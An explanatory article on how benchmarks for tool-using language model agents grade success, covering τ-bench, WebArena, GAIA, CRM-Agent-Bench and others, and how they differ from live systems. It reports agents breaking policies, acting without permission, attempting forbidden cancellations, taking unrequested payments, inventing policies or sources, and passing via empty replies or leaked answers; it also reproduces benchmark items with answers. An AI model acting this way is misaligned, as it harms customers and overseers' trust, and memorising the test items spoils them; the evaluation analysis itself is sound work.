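# How benchmarks define success for tool-using language model agents, and how this differs from live systems

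## What an agent benchmark score says

A benchmark for language model agents is a fixed set of tasks and a method, usually a computer program, for deciding whether an agent completed each one. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a database query or a web browser, over several steps. The headline score is normally the share of tasks the agent completed. Developers and buyers use these scores to compare models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that sound testing can inform decisions about which AI to buy and install, but that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

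### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund her $80 for a damaged kettle, and the shop gives the job to an agent. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it the customer's message, runs the tool calls it writes, returns the results and stops the model after a set number of turns. The environment is everything the agent can read or change through its tools: the order database, the payment system, the ticket queue and the customer, since the agent talks to her. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment (kettle delivered, $80 paid, no refund, ticket open). The state space is the set of all possible states, including those that result from mistakes, such as refunding $800 or paying a stranger.

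The agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, reads the refund policy, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. These actions and the observations returned after each one make up the trajectory.

The success rule is the condition that a run must meet, and the grader is the program, model or person that applies it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains a refund task much like this one. Its success rule combines a check of the state (ticket resolved, refund processed), three required tool calls, a limit of ten turns, and a second language model's grade of the agent's tone and explanations. Published benchmarks usually use fewer criteria, often only the state check. That check is still useful because an agent's own report is poor evidence. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's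 database holds no reservation.

The guide also points out that a test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together, which is easy to miss when scores appear next to model names. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research results. After Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and moved to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The guide does not report how much each change contributed to the gain.

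### Start state, end states, and what lies between

Most agent benchmarks share one formal picture. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, state it compactly for a benchmark of 40 personal-assistant tasks, in which agents work with real calendar, email, reminder and notes applications. Each task is a tuple (q, E_0, G, R, V). The prompt is q. E_0 is the starting environment, meaning the tools and their joint state s_0. G is the target, R a scoring rubric and V a program that does the verifying. The agent sees only q and E_0. Each of its actions moves the environment to a new state, and after H steps the run stops in a final state s_H. The run succeeds when

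s_H ∈ S_G

where S_G is the set of acceptable end states that the target specifies.

S_G has to be a set because a job can often end well in more than one way. The shop might accept a refund to the customer's card or, if she prefers, store credit. The set must also exclude the end state of a run that refunds the kettle but cancels another customer's order. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise benchmark builders to include every end state that a successful run could reach, and to check parts of the state that the task should have left unchanged.

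The other component is the transition from one state to the next. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark set on privately hosted websites, defines it as a deterministic function T: S × A → S, so the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. *VisualWebArena* (2024), which extends the design to tasks involving images, uses the same function and gives a reward of 1 at the final step if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. In both benchmarks, a shop's state changes only when the agent acts on it.

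Benchmarks differ in which part of the final condition they inspect:

- Interaction benchmarks, such as τ-bench with its simulated airline and shop, inspect the end state of a database or website.
- General-assistant benchmarks, such as GAIA, mostly inspect an answer and compare it with a stored one.
- Software-repair benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, inspect the behaviour of the repaired code by running tests on it.

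Liang and colleagues measured how scores change when the grader no longer checks the state. They rewrote their tasks so that agents only had to describe the changes they would make, and the average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59.7 to 64.6 for Qwen3.5-Plus. Two models give only a rough estimate of the gap. In one of the failures behind it, Qwen3.5-Plus produced a good briefing on a company's competitors but saved the follow-up events in a calendar file and the notes in a text file, so nothing appeared in the calendar or notes application, where the user would have looked.

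A benchmark can also appear state-based when it isn't. In MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system, a request to write to a patient's record doesn't change any record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) documents that the harness returns a success message to the agent, and the grader scores the agent's request.

### What the end state leaves out

Two runs that finish in the same state get the same grade, even if they took different steps. An agent that refunds a kettle without checking who is asking still passes if that person is the customer. WebArena's reward function formally takes the whole sequence of actions and states as input, so it could also grade the steps, but in practice it mostly checks outcomes, such as whether an order now exists.

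*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measures how often agents break rules while reaching the required outcomes. Its 47 simulated cases are based on real ones in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care, and its software checks each action, when the agent takes it, for permission, evidence and prohibited conduct. Across 14 models and 1,974 runs, agents reached all required outcomes 921 times. In 254 of those runs, or 28%, they broke at least one rule, most often by acting without a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and xAI's Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but the two tied at 52.5% when only runs with no broken rules were counted as successes.

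Two other studies found higher rates of violations in passing runs. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench and found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had passed, including cases where the agent told the customer about a policy that did not exist. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, so the exact percentages need some care. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ-bench's successor, though it also counted skipped confirmations and missing checks after an action, some of which a shop might tolerate. The rate depends on how strict the rules are, but none of the three studies found it to be small.

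One reason to ignore the path an agent takes is that agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers did not foresee, which is why Anthropic advises against grading a fixed sequence of tool calls. BABA-Bench mostly avoids this problem by setting conditions on individual actions without fixing their order. Asking a language model to judge the whole run is a weaker remedy if the judge lacks the evidence. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a suite of 300 tasks, a plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that graders found when they also used records of what the agent had done.

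A benchmark score also leaves out cost and time, unless the benchmark reports them separately, as STAGE-Claw does. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score on STAGE-Claw, 77.1, at $6.55 and about seven minutes per task. GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4, at $0.69 and a little over three minutes per task. For a shop that handles thousands of small refunds, GPT-5.4 might be the better choice. Cao and colleagues add that scores omit the customer's effort, since a success that takes 20 turns of conversation counts the same as one that takes three.

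A benchmark can also miss side effects in parts of the environment that it doesn't record. Liang and colleagues take snapshots of a task environment to confirm that it starts out the same each time. The snapshots cover calendar events for the next 30 days, note titles, reminder names and counts of certain emails, so they would not change if an agent emptied the body of an unrelated note or deleted an appointment six weeks away. Every benchmark has some limit of this kind, because the definition refers to "the full condition of the environment" but a program can compare only the fields it reads.

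### Two kinds of validity

Even within its scope, a benchmark can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. A score is evidence of ability only if two conditions hold, described by Zhu and colleagues, who audited ten well-known benchmarks. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

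A task may be invalid because an agent can pass it through a shortcut. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty replies passed these tasks because the database stayed unchanged. A task may also be invalid because it is unfair. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked for it in a particular location.

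When outcome validity fails, the result is either a false pass or a false fail. In a false pass, the grader accepts a run although the agent did not do the task properly, such as when a faulty code patch passes a limited set of tests. A false fail is a correct run that the grader rejects. For example, the CORE-Bench grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits.

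Whether an agent has completed a task properly can be a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task on τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Anthropic treats this as a limit of the test, but the airline might well agree with the grader.

### Live systems

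A live system, such as the shop's real customer-service desk, is one in actual use, where real people and other programs also change the system's state and depend on it. While the agent is reading the refund policy, a colleague may already have refunded the kettle by phone, the warehouse may scan the returned parcel, and the customer may ask her bank to reverse the payment. If the agent then pays her a second time, the shop has to ask for the money back. The customer and the desk's manager judge whether the case went well, and they may disagree.

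Another example is a cloud service with traffic, such as the shop's website, which runs on rented servers and takes orders all day. An agent asked to fix a slow checkout page works while traffic rises and falls, other engineers release their own changes, and automatic controls add and remove machines. Reversing a bad release restores the old code but does not recover the orders that failed in the meantime.

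In the notation above, the next state now depends on what everyone else did in the interval, as well as on the current state and the agent's action. Benchmark builders remove that added dependence on purpose, because a test that changes from day to day cannot compare two models fairly. STAGE-Claw's design rules forbid tasks that rely on real clocks or on outside data that can change, unless the builder has simulated the clock or data. Benchmarks with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, restore a little of the dependence on others' actions.

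*SWE-Shift* (2026) reproduces more of the conditions of a live system by changing a coding agent's workspace while it works. All 17 systems tested scored zero when a tool, a permission or a session protocol changed partway through, and again when the evidence they relied on had gone out of date. These scores call for some caution because, according to Anthropic's guide, when every attempt at a task fails, the task is more likely to be broken than the agent is to be incapable. Even so, agents developed in unchanging environments probably handle changing ones less well.

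### Eighty per cent of what?

On STAGE-Claw, Claude Opus 4.7 has a pass rate of 80.0%, which means it scored above the threshold of 60 on 32 of 40 tasks, with one run counted per task. Because a task can pass with any score above 60, some of the passes may have parts of the job missing.

The figure could be an estimate of either of two quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate. If the 40 tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of an 80% pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), about 6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 68% to 92%. But the tasks are not a random sample of anyone's workload,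 because they grew out of 40 scenarios that the researchers picked by hand.

Neither quantity measures performance in a live system, and neither distinguishes one failure from another. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that accuracy gives the same weight to a result in the wrong format and to a deleted production database. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If the shop's agent really did handle 80% of 1,000 refund requests correctly, 200 would go wrong. The manager would want to know how many of those were left open for a colleague to finish and how many were paid to the wrong person.

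## Reading the success rule when an agent must change a database or a website

τ-bench is the public benchmark most similar to the shop's refund desk. It appeared in 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a customer, works on the company's records and must follow the company's written rules. Its success rule is short enough to examine in full, and several later benchmarks build on it or try to fix it.

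### How τ-bench runs and grades a task

The relevant state is a database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor benchmark, reports 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders in the retail database, and 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in the airline one. The agent can access the database only through tools, some of which read records while others change them.

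As in WebArena, each action has a fixed effect and only the agent changes the records. An order marked "delivered" when the conversation starts keeps that status until the agent changes it.

The agent also receives a policy document of a few pages. The retail policy requires it to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even if she has already given her customer number. The agent may help only one customer per conversation. Before any action that changes the database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". The tools also enforce some of these restrictions by rejecting certain invalid calls, but the confirmation rule exists only in the document.

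In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It has a private instruction describing who the customer is and what they want, and it sees only the agent's messages. Because it words its replies differently each time, an agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt. τ-bench therefore also reports pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed.

When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

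r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. To compute r_action, the program takes a fresh copy of the database, applies the changes that a human annotator listed for the task, and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. If the two are identical, r_action is 1. For r_output, the program searches the agent's messages for strings that the annotator marked as necessary, usually amounts of money. If every string appears somewhere, r_output is 1. Many tasks require no strings, so their r_output is always 1. Because the two factors are multiplied, a run that fails either check scores 0, however small the error.

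### Mei Davis and the water bottle

In one retail task that illustrates the success rule, a simulated customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions the shop sells. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she asks how much each would save.

The customer can return the water bottle or exchange the bed and the chair, but not both, because all three items belong to a single delivered order and the policy allows returns and exchanges only while an order's status is "delivered". A return changes the status to "return requested", which rules out the exchange, and an exchange likewise rules out the return. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back, while exchanging the bed and the chair would save $41.64. So the correct outcome is one database write, which records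 the bottle's return with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must also contain "54.04" and "41.64".

The rule grades some possible runs as follows:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both amounts, waits for a "yes", returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes both amounts, returns the bottle without waiting for an answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
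| Returns the bottle but quotes only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts, then exchanges the bed and the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts, returns the bottle, also changes her home address | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent in the second row breaks the policy by changing the database without the customer's confirmation. It still gets full marks because the final database shows that the bottle is being returned, but not whether the agent asked Mei Davis first. The confirmation rule is meant to catch misunderstandings, and a misunderstanding that led to a wrong write would normally give the run a zero. τ-bench therefore penalises a missing confirmation only when it leads to a wrong result. A shop might want confirmation every time, since it cannot know in advance which customers the agent has misunderstood.

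Because the program compares the whole database, an unwanted change to a record unrelated to the request fails the run, as the last row shows. Zhu and colleagues credit τ-bench with this strength in their audit. Most of the rules described below are worse at catching such changes.

The string search is a cruder check, because a message that contains both amounts but attaches them to the wrong options would still satisfy r_output. In this task the mistake would probably be caught anyway, since the simulated customer would choose the exchange and the database would no longer match. When the customer only wants information, no later step exposes the error.

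### Why each task has a single outcome

In τ-bench, the set of acceptable end states, S_G, contains only one target database per task. An agent that reached a different but equally good outcome would be wrongly marked as failing. The task writers therefore had to rule out every alternative in advance, which they did in the customer's private instruction.

An airline task that Barres and colleagues reproduce specifies the customer's request in detail. Sophia Silva wants the exact flight she took on May 10, with a second passenger added, in economy, with an aisle seat and a middle seat together. If the price is over $500, she will travel alone. She wants no insurance, has no bags, and will pay only with a single travel certificate. A retail customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to cancel the air purifier or, if that isn't possible, the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card.

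Real customers seldom know exactly what they want at the start. Someone who calls an airline may not decide until she hears the prices, may change her mind halfway, or may ask which of two flights the agent would pick. A benchmark that fixes the outcome in advance excludes these cases, along with requests on which two competent employees would differ and cases where the agent could find the customer something better than she asked for. It tests whether an agent can learn a fully formed request through conversation, check it against the rules and carry it out precisely. That is a substantial part of the work at a refund desk, but it leaves out helping customers decide what they want.

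When the task writers overlook a choice, an agent can pass or fail by chance. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports tasks in the original where the customer has several payment cards and her instruction gives no way to choose between them. The agent has to pick one, and may or may not happen to pick the card recorded in the target database.

A benchmark can restore some uncertainty and still have a single correct outcome. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) builds tasks in the style of τ-bench, then removes two to five details from the customer's opening request, in addition to internal codes the customer would not know. The agent has to recover the missing information from the database or from the customer, by generating a small on-screen form for them to fill in. To succeed, it must produce one exact final database, which Claude Opus 5 did in at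 least one of three attempts on 46.67% of 300 tasks. This figure is hard to compare with τ-bench scores because the agent also has to build forms, which may account for some of the difficulty.

### The agent that does nothing

The best-known flaw in τ-bench is that an agent can pass the tasks with impossible requests, which it should refuse, by sending only empty replies. The target database for these tasks is the unchanged starting database, and the replies usually don't have to contain any particular string, so empty replies satisfy both factors of the reward.

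Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent in 2024 had passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%. The researchers also tested an agent that includes the entire database in its reply, which passes a few more tasks because the required string is stored in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

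An agent that left every impossible request alone would score at least 38%. GPT-4o scored 35%, so it must have failed some of those tasks, most likely by granting requests it should have refused. A weak agent can therefore fail the impossible tasks, but the rule scores a correct refusal the same as silence. It would also pass an agent that told the customer her refund was on its way and then did nothing, which is worse than silence in a live system.

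A reader can allow for this by giving the agent no credit for the impossible tasks. If an agent scores s on the 2024 airline tasks, its success rate on the remaining 62% is at least (s − 0.38) / 0.62. This bound is 76% for a score of 85%, but for a score of 35% it is below zero and therefore uninformative. The flaw was serious when agents scored in the thirties, but it matters much less for a strong agent, and hardly at all on the retail tasks.

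### A customer who also acts

In τ-bench only the agent can change anything, but Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent works on the phone company's records, while the simulated customer has a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its condition and 15 that change it. In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The agent can't fix either problem itself, so it has to ask him to check the phone, work out the cause from his answers and talk him through both repairs.

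Because of this, the telecom tasks judge success by one or more assertions, which are small tests of the final state, instead of comparing databases. John Smith's task succeeds if the phone's service status is "connected", whatever steps led to it. The researchers used a program to assemble the tasks from 15 groups of faults and to confirm that each task stays unsolved until the last repair is done. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which they selected 114.

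Exact matching catches every stray change, but it also rejects good outcomes that the task's writers did not foresee. Assertions accept those outcomes but miss any change they do not cover. If a task's assertions cover only the customer's connection, an agent that also switched the customer to a more expensive plan would still pass.

The models of 2025 struggled to share control with a customer. GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, GPT-4.1's telecom score rose by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in getting the customer to do the right thing, a skill that τ-bench's original domains test less.

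The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example when the customer stated a goal that contradicted its instruction.

| Domain | Conversations read | With a critical error | With a harmless error |
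|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

A critical error by the simulated customer makes the agent fail for reasons outside its control. With that customer model, this happened in roughly one in eight airline or retail conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, because a simulated customer who has to read the signal status from a tool is less likely to make it up.

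### Corrected releases, and scores in late 2026

τ²-bench also came with revised airline and retail tasks, after reviewers had gone through them looking for missing information and for more than one valid solution. A further release, τ³-bench, followed on 18 March 2026, according to Barres. Sierra, the company behind the series, describes a broad set of fixes from the community to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. A τ-bench score therefore means little without the version, since the same name covers different sets of tasks.

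Yano and colleagues still found faults in a revised version of the benchmark while translating it. They judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, either because nobody could solve them or because the correct answer was partly arbitrary. They also found a fault in how the software adds up scores. It treats an empty reply as a technical breakdown, tries again up to three times, and leaves the run out of the average if the replies stay empty. This inflates the score of an agent that often gives empty replies. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The audit by Zhu and colleagues had also found inflated scores, in that case because giving no reply counted as success on impossible tasks.

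For strong models the correction makes little difference. These are some of the corrected scores on the English tasks, each an average over three runs:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 85.7% | 92.7% |

On the Japanese tasks, which include the repairs, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7% on airline, 84.5% on retail and 99.4% on telecom. Telecom, where GPT-4.1 failed two times out of three in 2025, is close to solved.

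The airline column needs more careful reading, because invalid tasks explain much of why three quite different models score within a point of one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. On six that needed repair, it scored 27.8%, compared with 77.8% on their repaired Japanese versions. From these figures, about two-thirds of its airline failures fell on those six tasks, out of 50 in total. A difference of two or three points between leading models in this column would mostly reflect luck on faulty tasks, so it is a poor basis for a buyer's choice.

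### What other benchmarks check

AgentBench, a 2023 suite of eight environments, has no single success rule. In the operating-system and database environments, the score is the share of tasks solved. Questions over a knowledge graph get an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the answers returned and the correct ones, and web shopping earns partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's wishes. The overall score is a weighted average of these different measures, so it can rank models but does not show what share of any job an agent would complete. To estimate that share, a reader has to look at the score for the environment closest to the intended use.

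WebArena uses privately hosted websites and checks success in several ways. For tasks that require finding information, the grader either compares the agent's whole answer with a stored one or searches the answer for a required phrase. Where wording can vary, a language model judges whether the answer is equivalent to the stored one. For tasks that require changing something on a site, a program reads the relevant field or page element afterwards.

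Zhu and colleagues found weaknesses in how WebArena checks answers. Some checks only search for a phrase, so an agent can pass by listing everything it found. On tasks where the correct answer is that no answer exists, the model judge accepted an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing can pass, as in τ-bench. The judge also accepted wrong answers. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge passed it, although the total is 53 minutes and the stored answer is 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%, which is much less than τ-bench's 38% but enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

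The checks on changes have a different limit, since they read only the part of the site that the task concerns. An agent that posts the requested comment but also deletes someone else's would pass if the program looks only for the new comment.

In OSWorld, the agent controls a whole desktop computer, running in a virtual machine. After the run, a script written for the task checks parts of the machine's state, such as a file's contents or an application's settings. A pass is strong evidence that the requested change took place, except in some browser tasks whose scripts depended on live websites that have since changed. But the same limit applies, because an agent can take additional harmful actions that no script looks for, as Zhu and colleagues note. More is at stake on a desktop, where those actions could include deleting documents or changing security settings.

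In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps. Its graders compare the databases before and after the run and list every difference. Tests written for each task require certain changes and permit certain others. Any other change, such as an edit to an unrelated record, fails the run. As in τ-bench, the agent can take any route, and the tests can allow more than one acceptable final state. Deciding which changes are acceptable takes work for each task.

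### Checking the route as well as the result

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, go furthest in grading how an agent got to its result. The 555 tasks cover nine kinds of business work, among them retail, payments, travel and customer support. Each task carries what the researchers call a contract, a list of checks drawn from six families: required tool calls, their arguments, their order, the content of the replies, the final state, and things that must not happen. For a run with trajectory τ and final state x_T, the score is

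Y = ∏ c(τ, x_T)

where the product runs over the checks c that the task declares, each worth 0 or 1. It is τ-bench's multiplication with more factors. Programs apply every check except the one on replies, which goes to a language model that sees the customer's instruction and the agent's messages but none of the tool calls. A persuasive message therefore cannot make up for a missing transaction.

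Two runs show what the additional factors catch. In one, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was fine, and it made the required calls in the correct order. Only the state check failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. In the other, a customer asked GPT-5.5 to cancel somebody else's appointment. The agent tried twice, the system blocked both attempts, and the agent then sent a reply that the judge accepted as a proper refusal. Because the database ended in the correct state, τ-bench's rule would have passed this run, but CRM-Agent-Bench failed it for the attempt. A company whose live system has weaker safeguards than the test system needs to know about such attempts.

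Sixteen models scored between 64.32% and 83.60% in the main comparison, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at the top. On tasks with at least one prohibition, agents avoided everything forbidden in 91.2% of runs but met the whole contract in only 66.8%. Most failures on these tasks came from agents that broke no rules but left permitted work unfinished. This leaves a colleague with an open case, which is usually less harmful than a wrong payment.

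The checks cover less than the list of families suggests. Only 165 of the 555 tasks declare any prohibition, and only 45 protect records that the agent should leave alone. The programs run only the checks that a task declares. The researchers had an auditor who hadn't seen the programs' results judge 16 selected runs as business operations. The programs accepted ten and the auditor accepted eight. In one of the two disputed runs, the agent took a third payment of $55 after the customer had asked only for a receipt. In the other, the researchers had added an unrequested $1 transfer between accounts whose balances the task never mentioned. Comparing the whole database against a single target, as τ-bench does, would have caught both.

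Requiring particular tool calls also brings back the risk, described in Anthropic's guide, that a grader will reject a valid approach its designers did not foresee. Missing or mismatched required calls were the most common cause of failure for all sixteen models. In one such run, the payments, receipts and loyalty points were all correct, but the agent had skipped two entries in a transaction log. A business that uses the log for audits would consider this a failure, but another might not notice. Only 180 tasks declare an expected final state, so for many of the failures on required calls, the results don't show whether any record ended up wrong.

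The table sets the rules side by side.

| Benchmark | What the grader inspects | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | The whole final database against one target; required strings in the replies | Confirmation and other steps; whether a refusal took place; good outcomes other than the target |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Assertions about the final state of phone and account | The steps taken; changes the assertions do not mention |
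| AgentBench | A different measure in each of eight environments | Varies; the overall figure mixes success rates with partial credit |
| WebArena | Answers, by string or model judge; selected fields of a site | Surplus or wrong material around a correct phrase; changes elsewhere on the site |
| OSWorld | Selected files and settings of the final machine | Harmful extra actions outside the selection |
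| AppWorld | Required changes, and any change outside a permitted set | The steps taken |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Declared calls, arguments, order, replies, states and prohibitions | Anything a task does not declare, including most unrelated records |

CRM-Agent-Bench shows how much the choice of rule matters, because Banerjee and colleagues graded the same runs in more than one way. On the 402 tasks that have a check on the replies, Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 371 (92%) when only the replies count and 329 (82%) under the full contract, which also covers more than what the agent told the customer. GPT-4.1 Nano falls from 322 (80%) to 263 (65%). The order of the models changes as well. GPT-5.4 Nano ranks second of the sixteen on replies alone but fifth under the full contract, behind three Claude models and Gemini. Only a few tasks in a single round of runs separate the top models, so their exact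 ranks could easily shift, but all sixteen models lost between 27 and 59 passes under the full contract.

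## Reading the success rule when a general assistant must answer or act

People ask a general assistant for many kinds of help, from looking up a fact to ordering a cab. GAIA tests fact-finding, and its grader checks only the agent's final answer. Gaia2, its successor, gives the agent a simulated phone, and its grader checks every change the agent makes there. The benchmarks share a name and some designers, but a high score on GAIA is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on Gaia2.

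### One question, one short answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. Some come with a spreadsheet, picture or recording. Questions generally need at most one tool and five steps at Level 1, and five to ten steps at Level 2. Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. Agents search the real web, where pages change, so the question writers often specified a date or a version of the page.

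Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. The agent's instructions tell it to put this answer after a fixed label at the end, and to leave out units and thousands separators unless the question asks for them. A program then compares it with the stored answer:

r = 1 if N(a) = N(a*), and 0 otherwise

Here a is the agent's answer, a* is the stored one, and N is a normalisation that depends on the type of answer and removes differences that don't matter, such as a currency sign in front of a number. In one published example, GPT-4 added up a fast-food chain's sales from a spreadsheet and answered "$89706.00". It passed even though the stored answer has no dollar sign.

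One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. It asks who, in the smaller astronaut's NASA group, had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, ignoring anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. An agent could solve it like this:

1. It searches for the picture's archive page.
2. It reads that the picture shows Alan Bean on the Moon. The smaller figure is Pete Conrad, the photographer, reflected in Bean's visor. Conrad belonged to NASA's second group of astronauts, so the agent looks up the flights of all nine members.
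3. It calculates. Ed White flew only once, for 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, which is 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes. Nobody else in the group who flew spent less time in space.
4. It answers, and the program compares the answer with "White; 5876".

An agent that mistook Bean for the smaller astronaut would search the wrong group and find a different name. Because most errors along the way change the final answer, a match is good evidence that the agent did the work. But the rule is also sensitive to trivial differences in formatting. The published question asks for a comma in the number of minutes, while the stored answer has none, so whether "White; 5,876" passes depends on how the program treats punctuation.

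### What the answer leaves out

Grading by comparison takes almost no computation, needs no human or model judge, and always gives the same result for the same answer. Preparing the questions takes more work. Two more annotators answered each question independently, and only 68% of the questions came through unchanged. Mialon and colleagues repaired or dropped the rest, and they estimate two hours of work per question. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that reference solutions passed on all 165 questions in the public validation set. This shows that the grader accepts its stored answers, but it could still reject a correct answer that nobody anticipated.

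The rule doesn't check how the agent found its answer, a limitation that Mialon and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 without web access got some browsing questions right, mostly because it had memorised the intermediate facts. This may not matter to a user who only wants the answer, but someone who has to defend it in a report also needs the source. An agent with a correct answer gets full marks even if it invents the source.

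A useful answer also fails if it isn't in the expected form. Real users ask vaguer questions than those in GAIA, and a good assistant might reply with two possible figures and say which source seems more reliable. Mialon and colleagues left vague questions out because they are hard to grade.

Finally, the rule does not check for changes to the world. GAIA agents only need to navigate websites. The designers excluded uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings, partly to avoid spamming real sites. GAIA therefore has no equivalent of the refund, and an agent that did something harmful on the way to a correct answer would still pass.

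### From 15% to 93%

When GAIA appeared in November 2023, people scored 92% on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The GPT-4 score was generous because the researchers picked the plugins by hand for each question.

The top entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, is a system from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab that combines four models. It scores 93.36% overall on the test questions, with 97.85% on Level 1 and 87.76% on Level 3. With about 300 test questions, the standard error is around 1.4 percentage points, so the system is roughly level with the human annotators.

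The answers to the test questions are private. The validation questions and answers are public, and the organisers have closed the validation half of the leaderboard as "no longer informative". Many papers still report validation scores because anyone can compute them.

Public answers are a particular problem for agents that search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) describes how an agent can come across test answers while it works, even if they were not in its model's training data. eengad, a user of the site that hosts GAIA, reported in *Agents search for answers and find them in this repository* that a commercial research assistant had answered a Level 1 question by finding GAIA's own page.

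It is uncertain how much leaks raise scores. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), one agent scored 76.4% on the validation questions but 59.5% on an augmented set of 378. Leaks could explain the gap, but so could harder new questions. The agent's score fell by 25 points on Level 1 and not at all on Level 3, though Level 3 has only 26 original questions.

The harness matters at least as much. On Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a high reasoning setting scored 64.24% in one harness and 35.76% in another, at a similar cost.

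### Gaia2: a phone that changes while the agent thinks

Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the post that launched GAIA's successor, calls GAIA "read-only" and Gaia2 "read-and-write". In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) replaced the web with a simulated phone that has twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar, shopping and cabs. The agent operates the apps through 101 tools. The apps hold the messages, contacts and appointments of one of ten invented people.

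τ-bench's database waits for the agent, but Gaia2's clock keeps running while the model generates text. In the meantime a friend may reply or a driver may cancel.

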